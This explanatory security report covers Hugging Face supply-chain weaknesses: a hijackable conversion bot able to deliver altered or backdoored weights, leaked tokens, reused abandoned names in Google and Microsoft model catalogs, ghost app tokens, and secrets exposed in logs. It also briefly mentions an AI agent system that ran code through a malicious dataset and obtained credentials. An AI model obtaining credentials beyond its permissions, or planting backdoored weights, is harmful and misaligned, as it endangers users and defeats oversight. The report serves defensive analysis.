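The bot's token let its holder open a pull request in any public repository on the hub, which ordinary accounts can also do. According to Casey and colleagues, the service used to open pull requests from the account of whoever had requested the conversion, and Hugging Face introduced the bot's account only in March 2023. An attacker who stole the token would mainly have benefited from the bot's good reputation.

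The tokens that Lasso found for Meta's Llama repositories were much more powerful than the bot's token, because their holder could change the main branch without anyone's approval. An attacker with the bot's token would still have needed the owner to accept a proposed change.

Suppose OldMillLab still stored claim-sorter as a PyTorch file. An attacker who controlled the converter could enter the model's name, and the bot would open a pull request with a safetensors file containing altered weights. Harrow Mutual's job would keep loading the old file unless someone at the lab merged the pull request. The job would then find the newer commit the next night and load the altered weights, because Transformers prefers safetensors when a repository has both formats.

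The lab would have good reasons to merge the request, since it would come from an official account and offer a security improvement. In its standard message, Hugging Face tells owners that the new file is "equivalent" to the old one but safe, because nobody can put arbitrary code in it. The format does keep out arbitrary code, even when an attacker has made the file. But a hijacked converter would produce a file that isn't equivalent, and an owner couldn't tell by looking, since the file consists of millions of numbers.

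An owner can check a converted model with a program that compares its weights with those in the old file. They should match, because a legitimate conversion copies the weights. The old file is usually still available. Among the older repositories that Casey and colleagues studied, 98.7% of those that had used the converter kept the old file. Some owners tested converted models before merging, but this is less reliable because a backdoored model can pass any test that doesn't include its trigger.

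The Transformers library could also load files that a repository's owner had not accepted. Around the time of HiddenLayer's study, Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* changed what the library did when a program requested safetensors from a repository that had none. Instead of failing, the library looked for an open pull request with a safetensors file and loaded the model from there. If it found none, it had the conversion service create one, waited for it, and loaded the model from that pull request.

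For public models, the library accepted such a pull request only from the bot, to prevent strangers from supplying their own files. An attacker with the bot's token could have used this rule to deliver altered weights that no owner had approved. This would have put users at risk if they had set their software to require safetensors. HiddenLayer doesn't report testing this attack.

### How often owners accepted the bot's changes

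HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot. These were probably pull requests, since Casey and colleagues studied 43,596 conversion requests about half a year later. They found that owners had merged only 13.9% of them, about 6,000, and left 83.5% open, although HiddenLayer had written that owners widely accept the bot's changes "without dispute".

This doesn't necessarily contradict HiddenLayer. Anyone can request a conversion of anyone's model, so many of the open requests may be in unmaintained repositories. If owners turned down the remaining 2.6%, they merged about five in six of the requests they decided on. Casey and colleagues interpret the open requests as a possible sign of distrust, but some owners may never have seen them. The share of requests merged also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

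The rate was higher in another of their samples, where about 400 of 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and had changed in 2024 had added the format through the converter. But merging the bot's request counts as a change, so some repositories may be in the sample only because their owners merged one that year. The true rate for maintained models is probably lower than in this sample.

HiddenLayer found that Google and Microsoft had merged the bot's changes in some of their repositories. The two companies hosted 905 models on the hub in total, but HiddenLayer doesn't say how many of them the bot had changed. Among each company's ten most downloaded models, those with a merged change from the bot had 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. One of them was a Google image model with 3,836,972 of these downloads. Google had accepted the bot's request for this model and rejected someone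 else's edit to its description page.

These figures show how much a malicious change could have affected, but none of the changes is known to have been malicious. HiddenLayer saw no sign of compromise in the Google model and reports no altered model elsewhere, but it asked whether someone might have hijacked the service earlier. The audit shows that the script already had the flaw in March 2023, so an attacker may have had about eleven months to find it. Comparing old and new weights across the converted models would have been the best way to find out whether that had happened, but HiddenLayer doesn't report such a comparison.

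HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards. Hugging Face's response is less clear. Casey and colleagues noticed an unusually high number of conversions (131) on March 27, 2024, and guessed that Hugging Face had released a fixed version. They had no concrete evidence for this, and the high number could have had many other causes.

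### Tokens that users gave the converter

Users had to enter a token to convert a private model so that the service could see the repository. An attacker who hijacked the converter could have recorded each token as it was entered. HiddenLayer warned that the attacker could then view every private model and dataset the user could access and compromise the user's repository.

With a write token, the attacker could also change the user's public models without using the bot or needing anyone's approval. Such a token was potentially more dangerous than the bot's own, even though it gave access to far fewer repositories.

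HiddenLayer did not collect any user's token. Its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, uses stronger wording than the study, describing anyone who entered a token as "liable to have had their token stolen". Those users have reason to replace their tokens, but the study contains no evidence that anyone stole one.

### Unauthorized access to Spaces secrets

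Many Spaces need tokens, for instance to load a private model or use another company's paid service. Owners can store these tokens as secrets, which Hugging Face keeps separate from the app's code and supplies to the app when it runs. Doing so avoids the mistake behind the 2023 exposures.

On Friday, May 31, 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorized access to Spaces earlier that week. It suspected that someone could have read some of the secrets stored there. In a statement quoted by the security company Heimdal, Hugging Face said it had revoked "a number of HF tokens present in those secrets" and emailed their owners. According to Kovacs's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*, it also reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities, and outside forensic experts joined the investigation.

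Hugging Face recommended that users refresh "any key or token". Revoking its own tokens was not enough, because a Space's secrets can include keys to other companies' services, which Hugging Face cannot cancel. The owners had to replace each of those keys themselves.

Hugging Face did not say how many tokens were affected, either in the announcement or to the press. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that the company had not answered a request for comment before publication. The quoted passages also don't explain how the intruder got in or when the access began. Without a starting date, owners could not tell how far back to look for suspicious changes.

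### The token changes announced in May 2024

Along with the disclosure, Hugging Face announced the removal of organization tokens, such as the one Lasso had used to download a private Microsoft model. Misuse of an organization token is hard to trace because the token doesn't identify who used it, while a user's token at least points to one account.

Fine-grained tokens had become the default, and Hugging Face advised users to switch to them. The change did not affect existing tokens, so a write token created in 2023 and stored in a Space kept all its permissions until its owner replaced it or Hugging Face revoked it.

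Hugging Face also planned to retire the "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the classic ones could. More than two years later, its documentation still lists all three types.

The company also expanded its system for finding and invalidating leaked tokens, which is close to what Lasso had asked for. It began protecting Spaces secrets with a key management service, which controls the encryption keys separately from the secrets, so someone who copies only the encrypted secrets cannot read them. But an app needs its secrets in readable form while it runs, so encryption in storage would not have stopped malicious code inside the converter from reading the bot's token.

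None of the quoted passages mentions an altered model, and no later report has tied one to the incident. The passages also include no statement that Hugging Face had looked for altered models and found none. In a later break-in, an AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the hub's processing machines and obtained credentials. After that incident, Hugging Face did report, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. In 2024, owners who had kept a write token in a Space had to check for themselves, by looking for commits they didn't recognize in every repository the token could change.

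## Abandoned names in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogs in 2025

The owner of a leaked token can replace it, which locks out whoever copied it. But when an owner deletes an account, there may be nobody left to notice that a stranger has started using its name. In a September 2025 study, Saraf and Balassiano showed that such abandoned names could still reach customers of Google and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers.

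Google and Microsoft each offer a catalog of models that customers can run on the provider's computers after a few clicks. Many of the models come from Hugging Face. When a customer chooses one of these, the provider fetches it and sets up an endpoint, a server that takes requests from the customer's programs and returns the model's answers.

Legit Security's 2023 attack threatened people whose own code contained an old name. A catalog customer can be exposed just by picking an entry from the provider's list, without ever visiting Hugging Face.

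### Abandoning a name with and without an outage

The study covers both ways OldMillLab's name could have become dangerous. If an owner deletes an account with its models still in it, programs that request those models fail until a stranger recreates them. If the owner transfers the models before deleting the account, the hub redirects requests to the new location, so the programs keep working and users see no change at any point.

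The outage is a warning that developers can easily misread. If they look into the error, they will find that the account is gone. But if they only see the program fail on Monday and work on Tuesday, they may assume the hub had a temporary fault. Hardly anyone will see an error if the stranger registers the name within minutes.

According to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, a takeover after a transfer may arouse less suspicion. In the study's fictional example, another company buys DentalAI, which transfers its models to the buyer. DentalAI's administrators then delete the empty organization.

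DentalAI's empty account was the only thing that kept strangers from taking the name. Most people would not call its administrators careless for deleting it, since removing an unused account is usually good practice and the working redirect makes the deletion look safe.

### Verified models without an owner in Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running models, and Model Garden is its catalog. A green check mark next to a Hugging Face model meant Google had verified that customers could deploy it.

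For each Hugging Face model that Vertex AI offered for direct deployment, Saraf and Balassiano checked whether the author's account still existed. They found "several" orphaned models, which Google still listed and marked as verified even though their authors had deleted their organizations.

The check mark was accurate in a narrow sense, because Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models* uses "verified" to describe a model's deployment settings, which can be correct no matter who owns the model. On the same page, Google says it doesn't guarantee that models are free of malicious code and recommends that customers do their own security checks before using one in production. But a customer who sees a check mark beside a publisher's name on Google's site could easily assume that Google has checked the publisher too.

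The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and created a model with the same name as the orphaned one, adding code that opened a reverse shell to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the catalog entry, it fetched their model and the code ran, which let them run commands in the environment behind the endpoint. They later removed the malicious code from the repository.

This evidence is strong because the researchers carried out the whole attack through an entry that Google offered. By contrast, Legit Security registered "sberbank-ai" in 2023 but didn't report publishing anything under it.

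The damage an intruder could do from there is less clear. The reverse shell led into a dedicated container (an isolated environment for running one program) with limited scope within Google's cloud, and Unit 42 doesn't list what the container could reach. But even a well-isolated container has to handle the data the customer sends to the model. If Harrow Mutual deployed claim-sorter this way, an intruder could probably read the claims as they arrived and change the decisions the endpoint returned.

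The study also doesn't specify whether the code ran from a pickle file or from Python files in the repository, so it's unclear whether Google could have stopped this attack by accepting only safetensors.

It is also unclear how many customers would have chosen the entry. If the original owner had deleted the model along with the account, attempts to deploy it would have failed until the researchers recreated it, and customers would have had little reason to keep using it. If the owner had transferred the model before deleting the account, the entry could have worked throughout. The study's screenshot of an error page for the missing author doesn't show which happened, because the page would look the same in both cases.

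Other customers could have deployed the same entry while the malicious model was online. The researchers don't report whether anyone did, or how long the model stayed up.

### Google's daily scans

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. By the time the study appeared in September, Google was scanning its catalog daily for orphaned models. The scan marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them.

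A daily scan works well for names that nobody has claimed for weeks or months, but it is weaker against an attacker who acts quickly. If someone registers a name six hours after its owner deleted the account, the scan has only a one in four chance of running within those six hours. If it doesn't, the next scan finds an existing account with a model of the right name.

To catch that attacker, Google would have to check that the account is still the same one, not just that an account exists. For example, it could compare the account's creation date with the date Google first verified the model. Unit 42 doesn't describe what the scan compares, so it is unclear whether the scan would catch this attacker or a stranger who had registered an abandoned name before the scans began.

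A scan that only tried to download each model would miss transferred models, because the redirect makes the download succeed. The scan also has to look up the old owner's account, as the researchers did.

Google also runs Hugging Face's malware scanner on each model repository daily and removes any flagged model from the gallery page, according to *Use Hugging Face models*. According to Google Cloud's *Explore models*, as it stood in August 2026, Google blocks the deployment of models that the scanners classify as unsafe. Customers can still deploy models that are classified as suspicious or that may be able to run code, but Google labels them. These checks might detect an obvious reverse shell uploaded by a stranger, but they would not detect altered weights uploaded without any code. It is unclear whether Google already had these checks when Unit 42 ran its test.

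Vertex AI later turned out to have a similar problem with models that customers uploaded themselves. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* reported in June 2026 that Google's Python library stored uploads by default under a name that outsiders could predict from the customer's project ID and region. An attacker could create storage with that name first and receive the upload, because the library checked that the storage existed but not who owned it. In the researchers' test, an automated program replaced an uploaded model about a second before Google's service read it, and malicious code ran when they deployed the model. Google made the names unpredictable in March 2026 and added an ownership check in April. Unit 42 saw no real attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026).

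### The same attack on Azure AI Foundry

Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, also relied heavily on Hugging Face. Sambasivam (2025) wrote in *Microsoft and Hugging Face expand collaboration to accelerate Open-Source AI Innovation* that Azure developers had access to more than ten thousand Hugging Face models, and that Hugging Face had scanned all the models in the collection for vulnerabilities.

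Such a scan covers the files in a repository at the time. If the owner later deletes the account and a stranger recreates the model under the name listed in the catalog, the old result no longer applies.

Unit 42 again compared the catalog with the accounts on Hugging Face and found "several" models that customers could still deploy even though nobody held their authors' account names. The researchers registered one of the names, uploaded a model with a reverse shell and deployed it from the catalog. The shell connected and gave them the same permissions as the endpoint.

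On Azure, the harm depends on the endpoint's permissions. If Harrow Mutual had allowed its endpoint to read a storage account containing ten years of claims, the intruder could read them too. If the endpoint had no access to anything else, the intruder would need another weakness to get further. Unit 42 reasonably calls the result an "initial access point" into the user's Azure environment, but the researchers don't report going beyond the endpoint or list the permissions it had.

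### Microsoft's copies of the models

Press accounts differ on whether Microsoft responded. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* reports that both Google and Microsoft took steps to address the issue, but doesn't describe Microsoft's. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions only Google's scans, as do SC Media and Unit 42. Microsoft does not appear to have commented publicly on the study. Hackread's report is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft made a specific fix.

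Before the study came out, however, Microsoft had announced a change that would help. Sambasivam said in May 2025 that the company would store "certain model weights" on Azure so that customers could run those models without connecting to Hugging Face. By October, Hugging Face's *Microsoft Azure documentation* listed this as an existing feature, still only for certain models.

In July 2026, Hugging Face (2026) described a more thorough version for Foundry Managed Compute, a new Microsoft service then in preview. Microsoft downloads a model's weights from Hugging Face once, stores them in Azure and deploys every customer's copy from there. It accepts only weights in the safetensors format, and it excludes models that need custom Python code unless it has rigorously reviewed the code or removed the need for it.

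Once Microsoft has copied a model, a stranger who registers its abandoned name on Hugging Face can't change what Azure customers receive. Copying protects customers better than a daily scan because it doesn't depend on noticing that the owner has left.

The remaining danger is that a stranger already controls the name when Microsoft copies the model. Microsoft checks the weights against the model card (the repository's description page), but whoever controls the repository also writes the card. However, Microsoft mostly selects currently popular models, so it is unlikely to pick a long-abandoned one.

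None of these announcements mentions abandoned names or Unit 42. The 2026 article covers only the new service, so customers who deploy Hugging Face models on Azure in older ways can't assume that Microsoft holds a copy of them.

### "Thousands" of open-source projects

After testing the two catalogs, the researchers looked for abandoned names in open-source software. They searched GitHub for code that loads models from Hugging Face, extracted the models' names, and checked whether each model's author had deleted their account and left its name free to register.

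The researchers found thousands of susceptible repositories. Some were well-known projects that many GitHub users had bookmarked, and some belonged to prominent organizations. One project loaded an orphaned model directly in its code. Another used an orphaned model's name as the default for a command-line option, so anyone who ran the program without choosing a model would request that one. They also found abandoned names in documentation, model cards and example notebooks, which people often copy code from.

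Unit 42 withheld the projects' names and blurred them in its screenshots. This keeps attackers from using the study as a list of targets but also prevents other researchers from checking the count.

The study's only figure is "thousands" of repositories, and it doesn't report how many abandoned names those repositories use. That number could be much smaller, since developers copy each other's code. If 3,000 repositories all came from tutorials that used the same 30 models, an attacker could reach all of them by registering at most 30 names, and Hugging Face could protect them by blocking those names. If each repository used a different model, the attacker and Hugging Face would each have to deal with as many as 3,000 names. The study also doesn't report how many repositories the researchers searched, so the share of projects at risk is unknown.

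The total also combines projects that refer to deleted models with projects that refer to transferred ones. Code that requests a deleted model already fails, so its maintainers have probably replaced the name or abandoned the project. Projects that refer to transferred models are more likely to have active users because their code still works, and a separate count of them would have been more useful.

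Unit 42 doesn't report registering any of these names or running any of the projects with a malicious model. The study's opening sentence lists the thousands of projects with Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry as places where attackers could run code, but for the projects this is an inference. It is wrong for any project that pinned a commit, or that accepts only safetensors and uses a common model design.

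Still, even a small fraction of several thousand repositories could include many vulnerable users, because one popular project may run on thousands of machines.

### Kaggle and models that pass through several catalogs

Google also owns Kaggle, a site where data scientists share datasets, code and models. Its catalog offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found "several" whose author names were available to register. Unit 42 calls this an immediate risk to Kaggle's users.

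The evidence of a risk on Kaggle is weaker than for Vertex AI and Azure because Unit 42 doesn't report a test there. The risk depends on whether Kaggle fetches a model from Hugging Face each time someone uses it or keeps its own copy. If Kaggle copied the model before its author left Hugging Face, a stranger who registered the abandoned name could not affect Kaggle's users unless Kaggle updated its copy. In the other two tests, Vertex AI and Azure delivered the researchers' new model, so both must have fetched it from Hugging Face after the researchers took over the name.

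Catalogs can also hide where a model comes from. A developer can request a model through Google's Vertex AI library without writing code that contacts Hugging Face. A company that searched its software for Hugging Face's loading functions, as Unit 42 did on GitHub, would miss such a request. The company could also block its network from connecting to Hugging Face and still receive a stranger's model, because Google fetches it.

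### Why the names were still free

Unit 42 also told Hugging Face about the problem, but it reports no change by the company and writes that the risk "still exists". Neither Hugging Face nor Microsoft appears to have commented publicly on the study.

Hugging Face told Legit Security in 2023 that it already had a mechanism to protect popular namespaces. Unit 42's results raise doubts about how well that mechanism worked. Google Cloud says it automatically adds the latest and most popular Hugging Face models to Model Garden. If it already did so before 2025, at least some of the orphaned models in the catalog had probably been popular, yet Unit 42's researchers could register the name of one model's author.

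The mechanism may have covered renamed accounts but not deleted ones. Or the models may have been popular enough for Google's catalog but not for Hugging Face's threshold, which the company has never published. Unit 42 doesn't report the models' download counts, which would help decide between these explanations.

Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software-security company Sonatype, told Hackread that the attack was "essentially repo-jacking by another name". Calpouzos pointed out that some other platforms publish placeholder packages under deleted names so that attackers cannot claim them. The attack uses the same method as repo-jacking, but people who relied on renamed GitHub accounts had usually chosen the software themselves, whereas Google and Microsoft were offering the abandoned models to their own customers.

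Google and Microsoft can protect only the customers who get models through their catalogs. The GitHub projects that Unit 42 found fetch models directly from Hugging Face, so Google's scans and Microsoft's copies do not help the people who use those projects. These users can pin or copy each model themselves, as Unit 42 advises, but only Hugging Face can stop strangers from registering the old names.

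## Reused names and surviving tokens in hosted apps in 2026

*Your Space is My Zone*, a June 2026 study by Gu and colleagues of Hugging Face's hosted apps, found that the platform still let people register deleted account names. Unit 42 had found the same for model publishers a year earlier. The new study shows that a reused name can also endanger its new owner.

The researchers collected 972,546 public apps: 938,602 on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate (a service for running models online), and 8,604 on the Chinese hub ModelScope. They wrote a program called Insightor to search the apps' code and container images (packaged copies of an app with the software it needs) for weaknesses. They tested attacks only on their own apps and accounts. Of the three platforms, only Hugging Face had the two naming flaws described here.

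### How two names could give the same address

An app on Hugging Face, like a model, has a two-part name separated by a slash. Each app also gets its own web address, and because the first part of the address can't contain a slash, Hugging Face replaced the slash with a hyphen. If OldMillLab ran a public demonstration of its model under the name OldMillLab/claim-demo, the app's address would begin with "oldmilllab-claim-demo". But account names can contain hyphens too, so an app called "demo" in an account called "OldMillLab-claim" would produce the same address.

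Hugging Face had anticipated this and added a random suffix to the newer app's address if an existing app already had it. But once OldMillLab deleted its demo, the address became free, and the next app with a matching name received it without a suffix. A stranger could register "OldMillLab-claim" in advance, wait for the deletion, and then create an app named "demo" under that account.

In this attack the lab keeps its account and nobody else can publish as OldMillLab, so retiring the names of deleted accounts wouldn't prevent it. Hugging Face would also have to retire the addresses of deleted apps.

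A Hugging Face app's address matters because other websites can embed the app in their pages with an iframe, a frame that loads its content from another address. If an insurers' association had embedded the lab's demo, its page would show an error after the deletion and the stranger's app after the takeover. The association's code would not have changed, and the frame would still load from Hugging Face's domain. Visitors who pasted in a claim or typed a password that the app asked for would be giving it to the stranger.

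About 47% of the Hugging Face apps had a hyphen in their names. For 438,967 of them, at least one account name that would produce the same address was free. A stranger could exploit these apps if their owners deleted them, but most owners won't. The researchers saw 5,069 apps disappear in 30 days in April and May 2025. If hyphens were as common among those, roughly 2,400 addresses a month became available to strangers.

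Few of those addresses would be worth taking, since most apps don't appear on any other site. Using PublicWWW, a search engine for the source code of web pages, the researchers found 152 websites that embedded 172 apps. Nine of the sites, or about 6%, embedded a deleted app whose address a stranger could claim. Among them were image and voice generators and a face search site, where visitors might well upload photographs of other people. The real number is probably higher because the search engine doesn't cover the whole web. Still, the nine sites are a better measure of the present danger than the 438,967 apps. The researchers managed to contact eight of the nine.

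### Tokens that outlived a name's owner

Hugging Face also issues app tokens, each of which opens a single app. Unlike an access token, an app token is a signed string that expires after 24 hours. Hugging Face's servers accepted any unexpired app token with a valid signature, without checking whether the person who obtained it was still allowed to use the app.

Suppose OldMillLab has a well-known GitHub project called claim-demo but has not yet joined Hugging Face. A stranger registers the name OldMillLab there, creates a private app called claim-demo, obtains a token for it, and deletes both the app and the account. The lab then registers the freed name and creates its own private claim-demo app. The stranger's token, which Gu and colleagues call a ghost token, still opens the lab's app.

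The attack combines the two methods of takeover, because it needs a name that passes to a new owner and a token that keeps working. Like Harrow Mutual's nightly job, Hugging Face's own servers accepted a name without checking who owned it. OldMillLab could not have revoked the app token, because it had never requested the token and didn't know about it.

The finding is also good evidence that Hugging Face didn't hold such deleted names back for even a full day, because a ghost token works only if the name becomes available again before the token expires. It doesn't show how Hugging Face treats popular names, which the company told Legit Security it protected, because an account created and deleted within minutes has no time to become popular.

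To use a ghost token, the stranger has to guess the names of both the account and the app. The researchers checked how much GitHub would help with those guesses. Of 8,462 organizations with apps on Hugging Face, 4,329 had the same name as an organization on GitHub. Those 4,329 had published 10,548 apps, of which 515 had exactly the same name as one of the organization's GitHub repositories. For Mozilla's mozilla-ai account, seven out of ten apps matched.

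Gu and colleagues conclude that attackers can predict app names from GitHub well enough to make the attack feasible. The evidence is stronger for account names, about half of which matched, than for app names, fewer than one in twenty of which did. A match also doesn't show that the GitHub repository came first, and it would only help with guessing if it had.

Timing also limits the attack. Until the lab registers the name, the stranger can keep a token fresh with little effort by registering and deleting the account again every day. After that, the attack works only if the lab creates its app before the last token expires. A lab that registers on Monday and creates its first app on Friday is safe. The attack is therefore most dangerous to an organization that sets up its account and first app on the same day, under a name that outsiders expect.

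How much the stranger gains depends on the app's settings. Hugging Face's Dev Mode lets developers edit a running app from their own computers and accepts app tokens as proof of identity. If the lab turned Dev Mode on in time, the stranger could presumably change the app's code and copy its secrets.

### Secrets in logs that anyone could read

Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* tells developers to keep tokens out of an app's code and enter them as secrets in its settings. The 2024 break-in reported by SecurityWeek may have exposed such secrets. Gu and colleagues found that some apps leaked secrets by printing them to logs, for instance because a developer had added a line to check that a key was loading.

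Any Hugging Face user could request an app token for any public app and use it to read the app's logs. Developers had reason to think that only they could read those logs, because a 2021 entry in Hugging Face's *Spaces Changelog* describes them as viewable by users with write access, and the website showed the log button only to an app's developers. Replicate's logs were also readable, but only by someone who knew a random 26-character identifier. ModelScope restricted logs to administrators.

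On Hugging Face, 132,853 of the apps used secrets. Insightor flagged 936 of them because their code appeared to send a secret to the log. These developers had followed the official advice and may have exposed their keys anyway. The researchers checked 500 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 175 among all 936. Many of the false alarms came from apps that printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed the key only when a request failed. Apps that print the key after a failed request could still leak it, so 175 may be slightly too low.

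Insightor could also have missed many more leaks than it found. The researchers read the code of 100 apps that it had not flagged and found two leaks. They had chosen apps they considered especially risky, so they took the low rate as a sign that the program misses little elsewhere. But these apps differed from about 30,000 others that use secrets and write logs in that they also run system commands, which has no obvious connection to printing a key. If 2% of those 30,000 also leak, Insightor missed about 600 apps, more than three times as many as it correctly identified. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they don't justify much confidence in the program's coverage either.

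Hugging Face masked its own access tokens in the logs, which matters more for the security of models than the totals do. A write token that an app printed in full would have been unreadable there. The secrets that remained visible were mostly for other companies' services, such as OpenAI keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. These can cost their owners a lot of money, but they don't let anyone change a model on Hugging Face.

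The masking did not cover app tokens. Hugging Face passes these to an app in the web address, and common web server programs log every address they receive. Of 1,807 public apps with Dev Mode turned on, 15 leaked app tokens this way. Anyone who read one of those logs before the token expired could have opened the app's editor and copied its secrets, including any Hugging Face access token that the masking had kept out of the log.

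AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official app for training models, had the same logging behavior. Users run their own copies of it, and the study counts 32,678 public ones. That number is hard to reconcile with the study's total of 23,533 for all duplicated apps on Hugging Face. Only copies with Dev Mode turned on were open to this attack, and the study doesn't report how many had it on.

Some developers had ignored the official advice and put tokens directly into their apps. The researchers found 3,418 different credentials in code and container images across the three platforms, including about 125 Hugging Face tokens. One of these tokens belonged to Replicate's official Hugging Face account. It was in the container image of an official Replicate app and had spread from there to the images of 76 others. Unlike Lasso in 2023, Gu and colleagues don't report the tokens' permissions, so it is unclear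 whether someone could have used Replicate's token to change any models.

### From an app to a model repository

Control of an app does not by itself give control of a model, because Hugging Face stores each app's code in its own Git repository. Someone who took over OldMillLab's demo could show visitors false results or quietly load a different model, but Harrow Mutual's job would still request claim-sorter from the lab's model repository and receive the lab's files. An app that only reads a public model doesn't need a token.

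The danger comes from apps that hold a token with write permission, which is a normal arrangement. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, for example, describes an app that stores an access token so that it can upload a dataset it has generated. Whoever controls such an app can read the token and, if it also grants write access to OldMillLab's models, use it to replace claim-sorter.

An attacker can sometimes steal an app's secrets without first controlling the app. Some apps put a visitor's input into a system command without checking it, so the visitor can run their own commands and read the secrets. Insightor flagged 1,442 places where this seemed possible, and the researchers confirmed 83 of the 300 they checked. In one Hugging Face app with this flaw, the exposed secrets included a Hugging Face token. Masking tokens in logs doesn't prevent this, because the attacker reads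 the token directly.

Apps can also get write access from their visitors. Through the "Sign in with Hugging Face" button, an app can request permissions ranging from seeing a user's email address to changing or deleting all the user's personal repositories. A narrower permission lets the app create repositories and access only those. According to Hugging Face, an app gets access to an organization's repositories only if the user selects that organization. AutoTrain asks for write access because it has to upload the models it trains, so a hijacked copy would be unusually useful to an attacker.

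A stranger who takes over only a deleted app's address is in a much weaker position, because they don't get the old app's secrets and would have to persuade visitors to grant permissions to the new app. The address collision mainly threatens people who visit websites that still embed the old address. A ghost token for an app in Dev Mode could give an attacker write access to a model if the app's owner had stored a write token in the app.

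### What Hugging Face fixed

Gu and colleagues reported the ghost tokens and the readable logs to Hugging Face, which fixed "multiple issues" and paid them $2,369 in rewards. The study doesn't list the fixes. The researchers left the readable logs out of their 643 emails warning app owners, explaining that such platform flaws were still unfixed. They also talked with the platforms about masking other companies' secrets.

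The *Spaces Changelog* mentions no change to logs, app tokens or addresses through its latest entry, in March 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, since the page mostly announces new features. That entry introduces "protected" apps, which hide their source code but keep a public address, and recommends them for hosting whole websites. Hugging Face's *Changelog* also suggests them for internal tools and finished product demonstrations. A stranger could gain more by taking over an address as more people use them for such purposes.

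The researchers advise platforms to follow GitHub and restrict the reuse of important names. That would help people who still rely on a well-known publisher's old name, but it wouldn't stop ghost tokens, because only the attacker has used the name before. To stop them, Hugging Face would have to tie each app token to the app itself rather than its name, or cancel the token when someone deletes the app.

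## Measured exposure and known misuse

Gu and colleagues found about 125 Hugging Face tokens in hosted apps, but far more leak on GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face tokens on public GitHub in 2025, about as many as the year before. Nobody seems to publish a yearly count of abandoned names. The best figure is still Unit 42's from 2025, which is "thousands" of open-source projects.

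### What GitGuardian counted

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company scans new public commits on GitHub for strings that look like keys. It counts every match, untested, for types of key that have a distinctive format. For types that are easy to confuse with ordinary text, it counts only keys that worked when they first appeared. Hugging Face tokens have a distinctive format, so GitGuardian probably counted them without testing them.

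The source of the 130,000 figure doesn't report how many of those tokens worked or how many had write permission. It is also unclear whether a token pasted into five files counts once or five times. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 1,681 tokens from 2023, because Lasso had tested all of those.

Very roughly, the leaks of 2025 may have included between 500 and 5,000 working Hugging Face tokens that could write to an organization. The range is wide because the two sources differ on how many leaked credentials work. Of the secrets that GitGuardian found in configuration files for connecting AI models to outside tools, 8.8% worked, while the unsigned article about Lasso's study implies 85% for Hugging Face tokens. The estimate also assumes that the share of working tokens that can write to an organization is still what Lasso found, fewer than 5%. The true number could be lower,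 because of double counting and because new tokens are now fine-grained by default, but even 500 would be several times the 77 that Lasso found.

The number of Hugging Face leaks stayed level while public commits grew by 43%, so leaks per commit fell by about 30%. GitHub now blocks many common types of key before they become public, which may partly explain the drop.

Leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. The 64% covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian found them, although one heading in its report applies the figure to all secrets leaked in 2022. Both figures cover every type of secret, but Hugging Face tokens may not last as long, since the company said in 2024 that it was getting better at finding and canceling leaked tokens.

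### Leaks at leading AI companies

The cloud security company Wiz published its *Exposure Report* in November 2025. Its researchers studied the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except for a few with no presence on GitHub. They looked in places that an ordinary search misses: old commits, deleted copies of repositories, the logs of automated jobs, and the personal repositories of people who worked with each company. They found at least one verifiable leaked secret at 65% of the companies.

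One of these companies had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Another company, with 60 public repositories and 28 members, had no leak. A company can evidently keep its own repositories free of leaks and still be exposed through its employees' accounts.

The 65% includes every kind of secret, and Wiz doesn't say how many companies had leaked a Hugging Face token. At one company, a token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz doesn't say whether the token could also change them, so this is evidence of possible theft but not of a possible takeover. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the affected company or got no reply. By contrast, Meta, Google and Microsoft revoked their tokens on the day Lasso wrote to them.

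### How often developers pin models

The danger from both kinds of takeover depends heavily on how many developers pin their models. There seems to be no published measurement.

In the closest study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories. They then looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used the model's name. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. They note that Hugging Face recommends pinning but doesn't enforce it.

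The study can't show that few developers pin models to a specific commit. The researchers removed nearly all text values except the model's name to make patterns easier to find. This would have removed commit identifiers too, making pinned models look the same as unpinned ones. Developers who use flagged models may also be less careful than others.

The study is better evidence of what a hijacker could deliver. Nguyen and colleagues identified 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that its flaw could affect. In 553 of them, the code either used a loading function that had no safeguard or omitted or disabled the safeguard available. Separately, code in 48 places turned on "trust_remote_code", the option that Harrow Mutual's job uses.

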